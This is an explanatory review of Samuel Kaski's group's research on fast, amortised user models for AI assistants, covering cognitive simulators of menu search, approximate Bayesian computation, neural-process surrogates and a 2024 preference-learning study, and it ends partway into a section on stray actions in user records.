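# Samuel Kaski's work on differentiable and amortised user models

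## Why cognitive models were too slow for AI assistants before 2022

An AI system uses a user model to infer facts about an individual user and predict that user's actions. Recommender systems and search engines have long used simple user models, which infer a person's tastes from what the person accepts or rejects. Samuel Kaski, a computer scientist whose group works at Aalto University, the ELLIS Institute Finland and the University of Manchester, wants AI assistants to also infer what a person is trying to achieve and the mental limits they are working under. The assistant would have to do this during the interaction, from the few actions it has observed so far.

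Cognitive science already had programs that simulate people with such limits, but they were far too slow for AI assistants. In 2022, fitting one of these programs to a single person took more than an hour even with a new shortcut, and older methods needed weeks of processor time.

### The argument for modelling the person

*Modeling needs user modeling* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2023) uses drug design as its main example. A chemist often cannot write down the properties that a new molecule should have, because some are still unknown and the chemist knows others only tacitly. If software requires a full specification, the chemist can therefore only write a poor one, and every missing detail allows solutions that meet the specification but are useless to the chemist. An assistant could instead infer the goal from the chemist's choices.

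Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring goals from behaviour. It is difficult because people with different goals can make the same choices if they plan differently. A chemist who never tries an unfamiliar class of molecules may have good reasons to avoid it, or may not have thought that far ahead. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that the assistant must model the user's cognitive limits along with the goal, and that its starting assumptions about those limits should come from psychology and related fields. They concede that goals and limits cannot in general be inferred together from behaviour alone. The assistant therefore also needs prior knowledge about human cognition, and if that knowledge is wrong, its inferences will probably be wrong too.

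Data are also scarce. The assistant could learn faster by taking actions that provoke informative reactions, but those actions may not help the user. Using other people's records raises privacy problems.

The article is a position piece and reports no experiment. Kaski had presented some evidence that people do more than supply data in an earlier lecture, *Data analysis with humans* (2020). Participants could see a curve and had to help an algorithm that had no access to it find the highest point. The algorithm queried them for the curve's height at one place after another. Many participants gave answers that differed from the true heights to steer the search, and as a group they scored significantly higher than a baseline algorithm. A user model that treats such answers as plain measurements misrepresents the person, even when the steering helps, as it did here.

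### A simulated user searching a menu

Kaski's group took its account of mental limits from computational rationality, the theory that people act as well as their limited memory, perception and computation allow, so their apparent errors can be predicted from those limits. The modeller specifies the goal and the limits rather than the behaviour. A computer then finds the best behaviour within those limits, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a cognitive simulator, a program that produces human-like behaviour from stated goals and cognitive limits.

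A model of menu search that Xiuli Chen and colleagues published in 2015 became the group's test case. It simulates a person looking for one item in a drop-down menu of eight. In *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues (2019) used a slightly simplified version, in which the simulated user either looks at one of the eight items or gives up at each step. Looking at the target selects it. Looking at another item reveals how closely its meaning relates to the target, and sometimes also its length and the same facts about its neighbours. Each look carries a penalty equal to the time it takes. The user receives a large reward for finding the target, or for giving up when the menu does not contain it, and an equally large penalty for giving up when it does.

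Three numbers describe each user: how long each look lasts, how long it takes to select the item, and the probability that the user remembers the menu's layout. Memory changes the best strategy a lot. If the item is missing, a user who remembers the menu is right to give up after a single glance, even though this may seem careless.

Real people seem to do this. In *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016) compared the model with recordings of 21 people using menus. When the target was absent, the participants looked at the menu 1.9 times on average, whereas the model without memory predicted 6.0 looks. When the simulated user had a chance of recalling the menu, the prediction fell to 1.8. This is fairly good evidence for the memory assumption, because the researchers had fitted the model to completion times,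 not to the number of looks.

The simulated user has to learn its strategy before it can predict anything. This took 20 million practice searches in the 2016 version and about two hours of computing in the simplified one. Somebody who looks for longer or remembers less has a different best strategy, so each new setting of the three numbers requires retraining from the start.

### What the assistant has to compute

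Write θ for the user's parameters, meaning the goals and limits that set this user apart. Write π for the user's policy, the rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. The assistant can observe neither. It has a record D of situations and actions, (s₁, a₁) to (sₙ, aₙ), and it starts from a prior p(θ), which describes how common each kind of user is. Bayes' rule then gives

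p(θ, π | D) ∝ p(θ) · p(π | θ) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ)

The cognitive simulator models the factor p(π | θ), which describes which policies a user with parameters θ would adopt. The factors after it give the probability of the observed actions under a policy. Summing over all policies gives the posterior p(θ | D), the assistant's revised belief about the user.

To be of help, the assistant must also anticipate. The posterior predictive distribution gives the probabilities of the user's next actions, averaged over everything the user might be like given the behaviour seen so far:

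p(a′ | s′, D) = ∫ π(a′ | s′) p(θ, π | D) dθ dπ

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that there are two types of user, equally likely. Type A looks at the next item down the menu with probability 0.9. Type B jumps about, and looks at the next item with probability 0.3. The assistant then watches the user look at the next item. The posterior for type A is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

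and the chance of another such look is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which also happens to be 0.75. After a second look at the next item, the posterior for A rises to 0.90 and the predicted chance of a third to 0.84. An assistant that had settled on type A after the first look would have predicted the second with probability 0.9, which is more confidence than one observation supports.

### Inference without a likelihood

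The example is easy because it gives the probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3. A cognitive simulator produces behaviour without giving its probability, which statisticians call the likelihood. Finding the policy for any θ takes hours of training, and training does not always produce the same policy. When Kangasrääsiö and colleagues reran the menu model in 2016, the pattern of search varied from run to run, probably because several strategies are almost equally good. Nobody can write a formula for p(π | θ) in such a case. The records are often incomplete too. If a log holds only the time of each click, computing its probability means adding up the probabilities of all the eye-movement sequences that could have led to those clicks at those times.

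Likelihood-free inference avoids this calculation by comparing simulated with observed behaviour. In the variety that Kaski's group used, approximate Bayesian computation, a computer picks a candidate θ, trains the simulated user, runs it, and measures the discrepancy d between the simulated and the real record, for example the gap between their mean completion times. The probability that the discrepancy falls below a small threshold ε then takes the place of the likelihood:

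p_ε(D | θ) = P(d < ε | θ)

The method gives more weight to candidate values that produce a close match more often. Its simplest version tries values densely across the whole range, which is impractical when each one takes hours to test.

Bayesian optimisation tries fewer candidate parameter values. It fits a statistical curve, called a Gaussian process, to the discrepancies measured so far. The curve predicts the discrepancy at untried values and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then runs the next simulation where a good match looks likely or the uncertainty is large. The final curve gives an estimate of P(d < ε | θ) for every θ, so the search also produces an approximate posterior.

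With these tools, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues fitted the menu model separately to five people. For most of them, the individual model had smaller errors than a model of the whole group on at least three of four measures. The researchers had fitted the individual models to two of these measures, both completion times, so the comparison somewhat favours them. Still, it suggests that people differ in ways worth modelling. Each experiment took about a day on a computer cluster.

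Kangasrääsiö and colleagues measured the computing time more carefully in their 2019 study. They gave each of four methods around 700 hours of processor time to estimate the three numbers from the pooled data of ten people. Two were older techniques: grid search, which tries evenly spaced values, and Nelder–Mead, which moves step by step towards a better fit. None of the four had properly converged when the time ran out, and their estimates differed.

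| Method | Duration of a look | Time to select | Probability of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 260 ms | 150 ms | 0.61 |
| Nelder–Mead | 220 ms | 290 ms | 0.51 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 150 ms | 430 ms | 0.22 |
| Approximate Bayesian computation | 220 ms | 290 ms | 0.58 |

The estimates of recall range from a user who mostly does not remember the menu to one who mostly does, and an assistant should treat those two users differently. Bayesian optimisation alone also estimated that looks last 150 ms, shorter than the 225 to 400 ms reported in eye-movement research. Approximate Bayesian computation gave a higher estimate of 220 ms because it takes such prior knowledge into account.

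All this computing produced a single description of ten people taken together. To model individuals, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues repeated the procedure for seven users, trying up to 400 parameter settings for each. The pooled run had tested 420 settings in 28 hours on 20 parallel workers, so 400 settings would take about 27 hours per person at the same pace. Each of the seven users had also completed at least 196 searches. An assistant in the middle of a task has far less data than that and cannot wait a day.

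More realistic user models would be even slower. Çelikok and colleagues point out that if a user plans T steps ahead, the assistant must solve a T-step planning problem every time it evaluates the likelihood. Modelling a user who also reasons about what the assistant is doing requires further computation.

### A faster simulator in 2022

Retraining the simulated user for each candidate θ took most of the time. Moon, Do and colleagues, a South Korean team outside Kaski's group, removed that step in *Speeding up Inference with User Simulators through Policy Modulation* (2022). They trained a network that takes the user's parameters as input along with the state of the task, and drew new parameters for every training episode. The trained network can simulate any user whose parameters fall within the training range, without retraining.

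The task was clicking on a moving target with a mouse. Training a simulated user for one fixed setting took about two days. Training the general network took two to three days for each of three task instructions (to favour speed, accuracy or neither), but it could then simulate 900 trials in a new setting in less than a minute. The network lost little accuracy. Across 21 combinations of parameters and instructions, its success rates and completion times matched those of separately trained users with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

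Moon and colleagues still had to search over θ. For each of 20 participants, they ran a new Bayesian optimisation, simulating 900 trials at each of 100 settings, which took about an hour and a half per person. They compared this with the hundreds of hours that the menu model had needed. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but the reduction in computing time is clear, since training for two days at each of 100 settings would have taken more than six months.

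The estimates agreed moderately well with separate laboratory measurements of the same people for noise in speed perception (R² of 0.50) and precision of click timing (0.62), but not for noise in hand movements (0.01). Moon and colleagues suspect that hand noise varies too little between people to produce detectable differences in their clicking.

Spending an hour and a half fitting a cognitive model to each person is fast enough for a laboratory study, but a live assistant has to update its estimate of the user after every action. That became feasible only when Kaski's group replaced the slow simulator with a neural surrogate, which is fast and trainable.

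## How the 2023 method replaces the simulator with a neural network

To predict a user's next action by Bayes' rule, an assistant needs the posterior p(θ, π | D), which is slow to compute for a cognitive simulator. In *Differentiable user models*, Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2023) train a neural network without computing this posterior. They use the simulator to generate many artificial users, then train the network to predict some of a user's actions from others. This is called amortised inference because the slow computation happens once, in advance, and each new user needs only a pass through the network.

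### Two mappings trained together

*Differentiable User Models* defines the surrogate by two mappings. The mapping h takes the observed behaviour D and returns a probability distribution over a latent code z, a short list of numbers that stands for the user. The mapping g takes a situation s and a code z, and returns the probability of each action. So h does the inference and g takes the place of the simulated user's policy. Averaging over the possible codes gives the prediction, here called q:

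q(a′ | s′, D) = ∫ g(a′ | s′, z) h(z | D) dz

This has the same form as the posterior predictive distribution, with z in place of the parameters and the policy. Training looks for the h and g that predict best across all simulated users. With M for the task, such as a particular menu and the item to find in it, the objective is to maximise

E_{θ, M} E_π E_{D, s′, a′} [ log q(a′ | s′, D) ]

The first average is over tasks and users drawn from the prior, and the second is over the policies the simulator can produce for that user and task. The third is over the policy's behaviour, which is divided into the record D that h receives and a further action a′ in a situation s′. The logarithm is the score, which is highest when the surrogate gave a high probability to what the user did and drops sharply when the surrogate was confident and wrong.

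No posterior appears in this formula, yet maximising it leads to the right answer. Let p be the true posterior predictive distribution for a given D and s′. The average score is then

E_{a′∼p} [log q] = E_{a′∼p} [log p] − KL(p ‖ q)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are equal. The first term does not depend on the network, so the only way to raise the score is to bring q closer to p.

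In a simulation of 1,000 menu users from the earlier example, half are of type A, with a 0.9 chance of looking at the next item, and half are of type B, with a 0.3 chance. About 600 of them will start by looking at the next item, and about 450 of those will do it again. A network that predicts this second look with probability 0.75 gets an average score of −0.56 on these 600 users. If it treated them all as type A and predicted 0.9, it would get a lower score, −0.65. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards 0.75, the same value as Bayes' rule gave, although nobody tells the network which users are of type A.

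### The training loop

The procedure in *Differentiable User Models* repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw a user's parameters from the prior, and a task.
2. Run the simulator for this user and task to obtain a policy.
3. Let the policy act, and record the resulting trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions.
4. Change the weights of h and g slightly in the direction that improves the predictions.
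5. Return to the first step with a new user and task.

The second step can be very slow. Training a thousand simulated users separately in the simplified menu model would take about 2,000 hours of computing. These runs can be done in parallel, and a general policy network like the one Moon and colleagues trained in 2022 would remove most of the separate training. Even so, the total computing time may still exceed the time needed to fit one person by likelihood-free inference. The method saves time when the same initial computation is used for many users, or for many updates about the same user.

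After training, the assistant no longer uses the simulator. It passes the record of actions through h and the resulting code through g. After each new action, it adds an entry to the record and repeats both steps.

The prior matters more here than in ordinary Bayesian inference, where a modeller who doubts the prior can change it and recompute. The prior determines the training examples, so changing it means retraining the network, and the network never trains on users whom the prior excludes.

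### How a neural process represents a user

Hämäläinen and colleagues built the surrogate from a neural process, a type of network that Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Neural Processes*. A neural process takes a few observations of an unknown function and returns predictions with uncertainty. In a user model, that function maps situations to the person's actions. A neural process trains on many functions, rather than learning one from a lot of data as an ordinary network does, and so learns how they differ from one another.

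An encoder network e first turns each observed pair of situation and action into a vector. The model then averages these vectors:

r = (1/n) · [ e(s₁, a₁) + … + e(sₙ, aₙ) ]

Further layers take r and compute the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution for z. The encoder, the average and these layers make up h. The decoder, g, combines a sample of z with a new situation to make a prediction.

Averaging lets the network accept a record of any length and makes the order of the observations irrelevant. Order also has no effect on the result of Bayes' rule if the user's policy is fixed, because the rule just multiplies the probabilities of the actions. But a user's policy changes if they tire or learn the menu, and the average hides such changes unless the description of each situation includes something like the number of searches completed.

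All predictions about a user share the same z, which keeps them consistent. Before any observation, each of the first two looks in the example has a 0.6 chance of going to the next item. If the looks were independent, the chance that both do would be 0.36. The true figure is 0.45, because a user whose first look goes to the next item is probably of type A. The decoder makes each prediction separately, but *NPBoost* (2026) notes that averaging over a shared code such as z produces this kind of dependence.

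The integral over z usually has no exact formula, so neural processes train on a quantity that is never larger than the true score, called the evidence lower bound. It requires splitting each simulated user's behaviour. The context set D_C contains the actions that the assistant is supposed to have observed. The target set D_T contains the same actions and some others by the same user. In the form given by Kim, Mnih and colleagues (2019), in *Attentive Neural Processes*, and with the symbols used here, the bound is

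log q(a_T | s_T, D_C) ≥ E_{z∼h(z | D_T)} [ Σ log g(aᵢ | sᵢ, z) ] − KL( h(z | D_T) ‖ h(z | D_C) )

where the sum runs over the target set. The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can reproduce the user's actions. During training, h may compute those codes from the full target set, including the actions to be predicted. An assistant will not have that information, so the second term penalises any difference between the code distribution computed from the full set and the one computed from the context alone. Training also varies the size of both sets at random, which prepares the network for short records as well as long ones.

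### What averaging loses

Kim and colleagues found that plain neural processes underfit, so that their predictions can be inaccurate even at points already in the observed data. A user model with this fault might assign a low probability to an item that the user has just chosen in the same situation. Kim and colleagues suspected that the cause was the averaging step, which gives every observation the same weight and so makes it hard for the decoder to use the ones most relevant to a given prediction.

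The remedy is cross-attention. For each new situation, the network computes how relevant each past observation is and builds a second summary weighted by relevance. The decoder receives this summary along with z. In tests on random curves, enlarging the plain network's summary helped only up to a point, while the best version with attention reached a lower error in a tenth of the training time. Prediction takes more computation because the network compares every new situation with every past one, but the increase is small for a record of a few dozen actions. More important for a user model, some information about the person now reaches the decoder without passing through z.

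Young's *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analysed the loss of accuracy for Gaussian processes, where the exact answer is known. Some error arises because the summary has a fixed length and cannot hold every detail of the observations. More arises from using a single encoder for all cases. In the simplest case, with plain averaging, this second error shrinks only as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Both errors probably affect user models too, although Young's proofs do not cover user models.

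Young's third source of error is specific to Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty depends on where the observations lie, not on their values. In a neural process, the values also affect the uncertainty, which is a mistake when modelling a Gaussian process but correct for a user model. In the example, the probability that the user is of type A is 0.75 after one look at the next item and 0.125 after one jump elsewhere, so the assistant should be more certain of the user's type after the jump.

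### Why not adapt a network to each user

Training one ordinary network on everybody's behaviour would produce a model of the average user, who may resemble no real user. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) illustrate this in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* with sine waves that start at random points in their cycle. These waves average to zero everywhere, so a network trained on all of them learns a flat line.

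Meta-learning, or learning how to learn new tasks quickly, offers a way round this. MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, searches for starting weights w that a little further training can adapt to any task. If each task is a user u and L_u is the prediction error for that user, one step of adaptation gives

w_u = w − α ∇L_u(w)

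where α sets the size of the step and the gradient ∇L_u(w) gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. MAML chooses w so that the error after adaptation, L_u(w_u), is small on average, measured on data that the adaptation did not use. This means computing gradients through the adaptation itself. Reptile, the algorithm that Nichol and colleagues introduced, avoids that complication. It trains on one task for several steps and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result:

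w ← w + ε (w_u − w)

Both methods still have to train the network briefly on each new user. In the sine-wave example, the adaptation took 32 gradient steps on ten observed points. An assistant would have to repeat these steps as it observed new actions, and would end up with one adapted network instead of a distribution over possible kinds of user. The neural process learns how to adapt during its initial training, so it needs no gradient steps during use.

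This speed has a drawback for unusual users. Nichol and colleagues argue that MAML generalises better than recurrent networks that store the whole learning procedure in their weights, because gradient descent remains a sensible way to learn even from data unlike the training tasks. Their argument seems to apply to neural processes too. If a person behaves like none of the simulated users, h still returns a code, and if that code is wrong, a longer record may not correct it.

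### What differentiability makes possible

Most cognitive simulators choose between discrete actions and contain a whole reinforcement-learning run, so it is impractical to calculate how a small change in the input would alter the behaviour. The surrogate is differentiable, so software can compute how the probability of an action changes with the code z or with any continuous feature of the situation. A developer could therefore place the user model inside a larger network, such as an assistant's, and train the two together.

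The gradients come from the surrogate network and can differ from the simulator's. A network can predict actions well in the situations it was trained on and still have the wrong gradients between them, so an assistant that optimises its advice using these gradients may choose advice that scores well only because of the surrogate's errors.

*Differentiable User Models* also proposes using the surrogates inside probabilistic programs, which are statistical models written as code so that general-purpose software can carry out the inference. A user model could then be combined with other components, such as a model of the task. The paper leaves this to future work.

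### The code does not explain the user

Training cannot give the individual numbers in the latent code z a fixed meaning, such as memory span. If someone reversed the sign of every number in z and adjusted g to match, every prediction would stay the same, and so would the training score. The assistant can predict that a user will take a long time to find an item without knowing whether the cause is poor recall of the menu or slow reading. That is enough to anticipate the next action but not to choose the right help, since keeping the menu's layout fixed helps people remember it but does little for a slow reader.

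The network's predictions may also violate the simulator's rules. In the simulator, a menu search ends when the user looks at the target, but the network learns this only from examples and may give some probability to a further look. Several predictions taken together may also violate the rules of probability. Exact inference gives a sequence of actions the same probability whether it predicts them all at once or one by one, adding each to the record before predicting the next. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that neural processes do not guarantee this.

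Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023), in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, keep the named parameters, θ. They too train a network on simulated users, but the network estimates θ itself, returning a distribution that approximates p(θ | D). They applied it to menu search, pointing and touchscreen typing. For menu search, the network reduces the observed behaviour to 32 numbers and uses them to turn random noise into plausible parameter values.

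The researchers could check the estimates because the parameters of simulated users are known. In the supplementary material, they report the agreement as R² for four parameters of the menu model, including the probability of noticing the meaning of neighbouring items during a look. All the test users were drawn from a uniform prior. They trained one network on the same prior and the other on a prior based on published estimates.

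| Parameter | Trained on the same prior | Trained on published estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of a look | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Time to select | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probability of recall | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Probability of noticing neighbours' meaning | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The method recovers some of the named parameters but not all, so naming a parameter in the model does not guarantee that its value can be estimated from behaviour. It estimates the two durations well and recall fairly well, but the last parameter poorly even under the better condition. The drop in the second column shows how much the estimates depend on the training population, even with the same simulator. For pointing, the network recovered noise in speed perception very well (0.94) but noise in hand movements poorly (0.38). Hand noise had also failed to match laboratory measurements in 2022. A simpler network that returned a single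 best value for each parameter recovered hand noise better (0.65) but could not express how uncertain it was.

Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee also trained policy networks that accept the named parameters θ as an input, so an assistant could estimate θ and then simulate what a user with those parameters would do next. For many tasks this looks better, since it gives both a prediction and a possible explanation. It works less well when users with the same θ can behave differently. The menu model, for example, can learn more than one search pattern from the same parameters, and a single policy network would reproduce only one of them. Hämäläinen and colleagues' code can represent such differences, because their objective rewards predicting what the user does, whether or not the parameters explain it.

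## Tests on simulated users in 2023 and human choices in 2024

Hämäläinen and colleagues tested their surrogate on simulated users, first to predict what the users would do and then to help them search a menu. The surrogate was fast and did almost as well as possible with perfect knowledge of the user. But the researchers did not run likelihood-free inference, the method they wanted to replace, and no real people took part. In 2024, Kaski's group used human data with a related surrogate for a different kind of behaviour.

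### Predicting simulated users

In the first experiment, simulated users moved around a 10-by-10 grid. The researchers trained the surrogate on 10,000 such users and compared it with an oracle, a predictor that knows each user's true parameters. A neural process with attention performed almost as well as the oracle.

The second experiment used the menu search model. Accuracy here is the share of the user's actions that a method predicts correctly, and an episode is one complete search.

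| Method | Episodes observed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | none | 0.921 |
| Neural process | 1 | 0.953 |
| Neural process | 9 | 0.955 |
| Reptile | 9 | 0.954 |
| Oracle | none needed | 0.970 |

Personalisation can improve predictions only slightly in this task. A model that treats all users alike already predicts more than 90% of actions correctly, and perfect knowledge of the user adds only 4.9 percentage points. The neural process achieves about two thirds of that gain after one search, and eight more searches add almost nothing. Exact inference should approach the accuracy of perfect knowledge as it observes more searches, so the plateau suggests that the network limits accuracy, although nine searches may be too few to tell.

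After nine searches, Reptile, which briefly retrains a network for each user, performs about as well as the neural process. The main argument for the neural process is therefore its speed.

### Helping a simulated user search

In the third experiment, an assistant had to work out quickly which menu item the user wanted, while the user was still searching. The average search took 4.774 seconds without help and 2.590 seconds with an assistant that used the neural process, a reduction of 45.7%. With an assistant that knew the target from the start, it took 2.577 seconds, so better inference could have shortened the search by only another 0.013 seconds.

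Each prediction took the neural process about 8 ms. MAML and Reptile took more than 1,000 ms, long enough for a person to look at two to four more items. That delay would make them nearly useless in a search that lasts under three seconds. A plain transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was faster than the neural process at about 1 ms, but it saved only 38.8% of the search time. A user could hardly notice the difference between 1 and 8 ms, so the neural process was the better choice.

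These savings assume that the assistant can track the user's gaze, which ordinary computers do not do, and that the user partly trusts its help. Both assumptions are reasonable in a demonstration, but the second is a claim about human behaviour. Someone who ignores the assistant, or stops to check each suggestion, would save less time.

### The comparison that is missing

In an earlier version of the paper, for a 2022 workshop, Kaski and his colleagues claimed to model users about as well as likelihood-free inference in less than a hundred-millionth of the computing time. That speed-up is plausible in comparison with the older methods. At the pace that Kangasrääsiö and colleagues reported, trying 400 parameter settings to fit the menu model to one person takes about 540 hours of processor time, roughly 240 million times as long as an 8 ms prediction. The faster simulator that Moon, Do and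 colleagues built in 2022 took an hour and a half per person on a different task, which would cut the advantage to a factor of about 700,000. Neither ratio includes the time spent training the surrogate.

The evidence for "comparable" is weaker. In the gridworld, the researchers included a Bayesian optimisation baseline, but it had probably not converged. In menu search, they compared against only the oracle, the population average and the other neural networks.

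The oracle's score sets a likely ceiling on the missing result for likelihood-free inference, because a method that has to infer the parameters should not beat one that is given them. In menu search that ceiling is 0.970, 1.5 points above the neural process. "Comparable" is therefore probably true of accuracy, partly because the task is too easy to separate good methods. But accuracy depends only on which action a method gives the highest probability. An assistant also needs estimates of how uncertain each prediction is, and likelihood-free inference might have given better ones. Fitting ten simulated users would have taken about 11 days on 20 parallel workers, which is slow but feasible.

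### A simulator with random errors

The oracle comparison also relies on the simulator being correct. Hämäläinen and colleagues tested a case of misspecification, where the user model does not match how real users behave. They made a faulty menu simulator in which about 35% of eye movements were random, and used simulated users from the correct simulator in place of real people.

A surrogate trained only on the faulty simulator predicted these "real" users with an accuracy of 0.852 to 0.865, well above the faulty simulator's own 0.65, so the network removed much of the noise. This worked because random looks scatter over the whole menu, and the most likely next look is usually still the sensible one. The surrogate was still less accurate than the population average, at 0.921. With a simulator this poor, an assistant would do better to learn the average behaviour of real users than to personalise.

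Developers might instead combine simulated data with records of real users. In this test, data from the faulty simulator helped only when there were fewer than 200 "real" users, so a bad simulator can be useful early in a project but soon becomes a hindrance.

Random errors are also the easiest kind to correct. If real people consistently skipped items that the simulated user would read, the simulator's most likely action would be wrong, and more simulations would only repeat the mistake. Hämäläinen and colleagues left such systematic biases to future work. These biases matter more for a real assistant, because cognitive models simplify people in systematic ways.

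### A surrogate for human choices

In 2024, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, tested a surrogate on recorded choices by real people. Preference learning infers what somebody values from their choices between options. It assumes a utility function f, which gives each option x a number for how much the person values it. The usual Bradley–Terry model says that a person picks option xᵢ with probability

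p(xᵢ) = exp(β f(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β f(xⱼ))

where β sets how consistently the person picks the best option. Under this formula, the odds between two options never depend on what else is on offer. Real choices often violate this. De Peuter and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% one to London, both with free coffee. A third option, London without coffee, should attract nobody, yet adding it might raise the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. Psychologists call this a context effect. A system that relies on Bradley–Terry would wrongly conclude that people had come to value London more.

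The surrogate replaces a cognitive model that Andrew Howes and colleagues published in 2016, which explains context effects through computational rationality. In this model, people cannot see exactly how much an option is worth to them. They have a noisy estimate of each option's utility and a second source of information, noisy comparisons of the options on each attribute, such as price. They then choose the option with the highest expected utility given both:

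y = argmaxᵢ E[ uᵢ | ũ, õ, w, θ ]

Here ũ stands for the noisy estimates, õ for the comparisons, and w for the person's preferences. In this model θ covers only the person's limits: the noise in the estimates, the chance of a wrong comparison, and how far two values must differ before the person notices. London with coffee is at least as good as London without it in every respect. Someone unsure what a trip to London is worth treats this as evidence in favour of London with coffee, so they choose it more often even though their preferences have not changed.

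An assistant sees the options and the person's choice, but not the noisy impressions behind it. To compute the probability of that choice, it must average over every set of impressions the person might have had, and finding the expected utilities for each set requires another average. De Peuter and colleagues trained a neural network for each average. One network learns to predict the true utilities from the noisy impressions. Because training minimises squared error, its best possible output is the expected utility. The other network learns to predict the resulting choice directly from the options, w and θ.

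In a test with gambles, the first network ranked three options in the same order as the original model's slower calculation in 92% of cases. The second reproduced the original range of context effects, though it responded less to changes in the noise.

### How well it predicted people

De Peuter and colleagues used four existing sets of human choices:

- which of three hotels people preferred, given price and rating
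- which of two voting districts looked more compact
- which of six hypothetical alternative-fuel cars people would choose
- which of three rental properties offered the best value.

They compared the surrogate with Bradley–Terry and two variants of it. One variant assumes that people attend only to the attributes that differ most between the options, and it performed almost exactly like Bradley–Terry. The other, the linear context logit, learns from data how the available options change the weight of each attribute.

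The surrogate alone lost to the linear context logit on two of the four datasets. De Peuter and colleagues suspected that the cognitive model was missing something: in people, one attribute may affect how much another matters. They therefore built a combined model, which replaces the preferences w with

w + A x̄

where x̄ holds the average attributes of the options on offer and the matrix A describes how they shift the weights. The surrogate is differentiable, so gradient descent could learn A from the human choices. The table gives each model's total prediction error on choices held back from fitting (the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better).

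| Choices | Bradley–Terry | Linear context logit | Surrogate | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined model did significantly better than all three baselines on every dataset except cars, but the improvements were small. For hotels, the typical probability given to the option a person chose rose from 0.39 under Bradley–Terry to 0.41 under the combined model. Guessing would give 0.33. For rental properties, the probability rose from 0.53 to 0.55.

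The failure on cars probably comes from a lack of training data. The surrogate needs many sets of options to learn from, and the researchers could normally generate new ones. But the car descriptions depended on the participant; for example, prices were expressed relative to income. The researchers did not know enough to generate realistic new sets, so they had to train on the few that appeared in the study.

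A model that predicts choices better may not give a better account of what people value. De Peuter and colleagues could check this with the district data, because small groups had also ranked larger sets of districts by compactness. With each model, they inferred a utility function from the pairwise choices and compared the ranking it implied with the human rankings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the surrogate scored 0.62, the combined model 0.53, the linear context logit 0.29 and Bradley–Terry 0.16.

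This looks like the strongest result in the paper, but it depends on extra constraints on the parameters. Without them, the surrogate scored −0.17, worse than plain Bradley–Terry. The researchers think that participants disagreed about what compactness means, and that the model fitted this disagreement as context effects. They chose a prior that treats it as noise in the utility estimates instead, and tuned the constraints on one of the six rankings used for the final score. The explanation is plausible, but a test on rankings not used for tuning would make it more convincing.

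### From choices to an assistant

De Peuter and colleagues used three of the four datasets to fit a single set of preferences to many people. Only the rental data contained enough choices per person, between 530 and 1,060, to model individuals. For 75 of these participants, they simulated an interview. At each step, the program picked the recorded question whose answer was expected to be most informative, looked up the participant's answer, and updated its model of the participant. After each of the 25 questions, the surrogate and the combined model predicted the participants' remaining choices significantly better than the baselines. Their lead over the linear context logit was much clearer than with large amounts of data, because the logit has to learn context effects that the cognitive model already contains.

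This is good evidence for Kaski's original argument that building psychology into a user model helps when data about the person are scarce. But the computation for each participant's interview took an average of 20 hours on two processor cores, or about 48 minutes per question. The combined model took twice as long, while Bradley–Terry needed eight seconds for the whole interview. The surrogate makes it quick to compute the probability of a choice, but De Peuter and colleagues still searched for each person's parameters separately, tracking up to five million candidate combinations, and estimated the value of every unused question at each step. They amortised only the simulator, whereas the 2023 method also amortised the inference.

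The paper also applies the surrogate to three design problems: the front of a car, a water drainage network, and routes for synthesising molecules. For the car and the drainage network, the system could recommend good designs after about ten questions. But the surrogate also generated the simulated designers' answers, so the user model was correct by construction. In the chemistry test, the system's routes suited simulated chemists better than routes from AiZynthFinder, a standard planning program. This is not surprising, since AiZynthFinder uses one fixed scoring rule for everybody.

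The 2024 work therefore addresses part of the criticism of the 2023 paper. It shows that a surrogate for a cognitive model can predict real people better than common alternatives, and that learning from human data can partly correct a systematic gap in the model. It does not test the neural process on real people, or any surrogate on multi-step human behaviour such as menu search, and no participant received help from an assistant.

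Another group with members at Aalto has run a live test of this kind. Moon, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a network only on simulated users and then used it to help real people select targets in three-dimensional space. It inferred the intended target in 5 to 10 ms and cut selection errors by 71% and completion time by 35%. Pointing is simpler than planning or weighing up options, but the result shows that a network trained only on simulated users can help real ones.

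### When the record contains stray actions

Real users also get distracted, guess, or press a key by accident. In the 2023 test of misspecification, only the simulator included the random actions. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) studied the opposite case in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, where a network trained on clean simulations receives a record with a few stray responses. An assistant is more likely to face this case.

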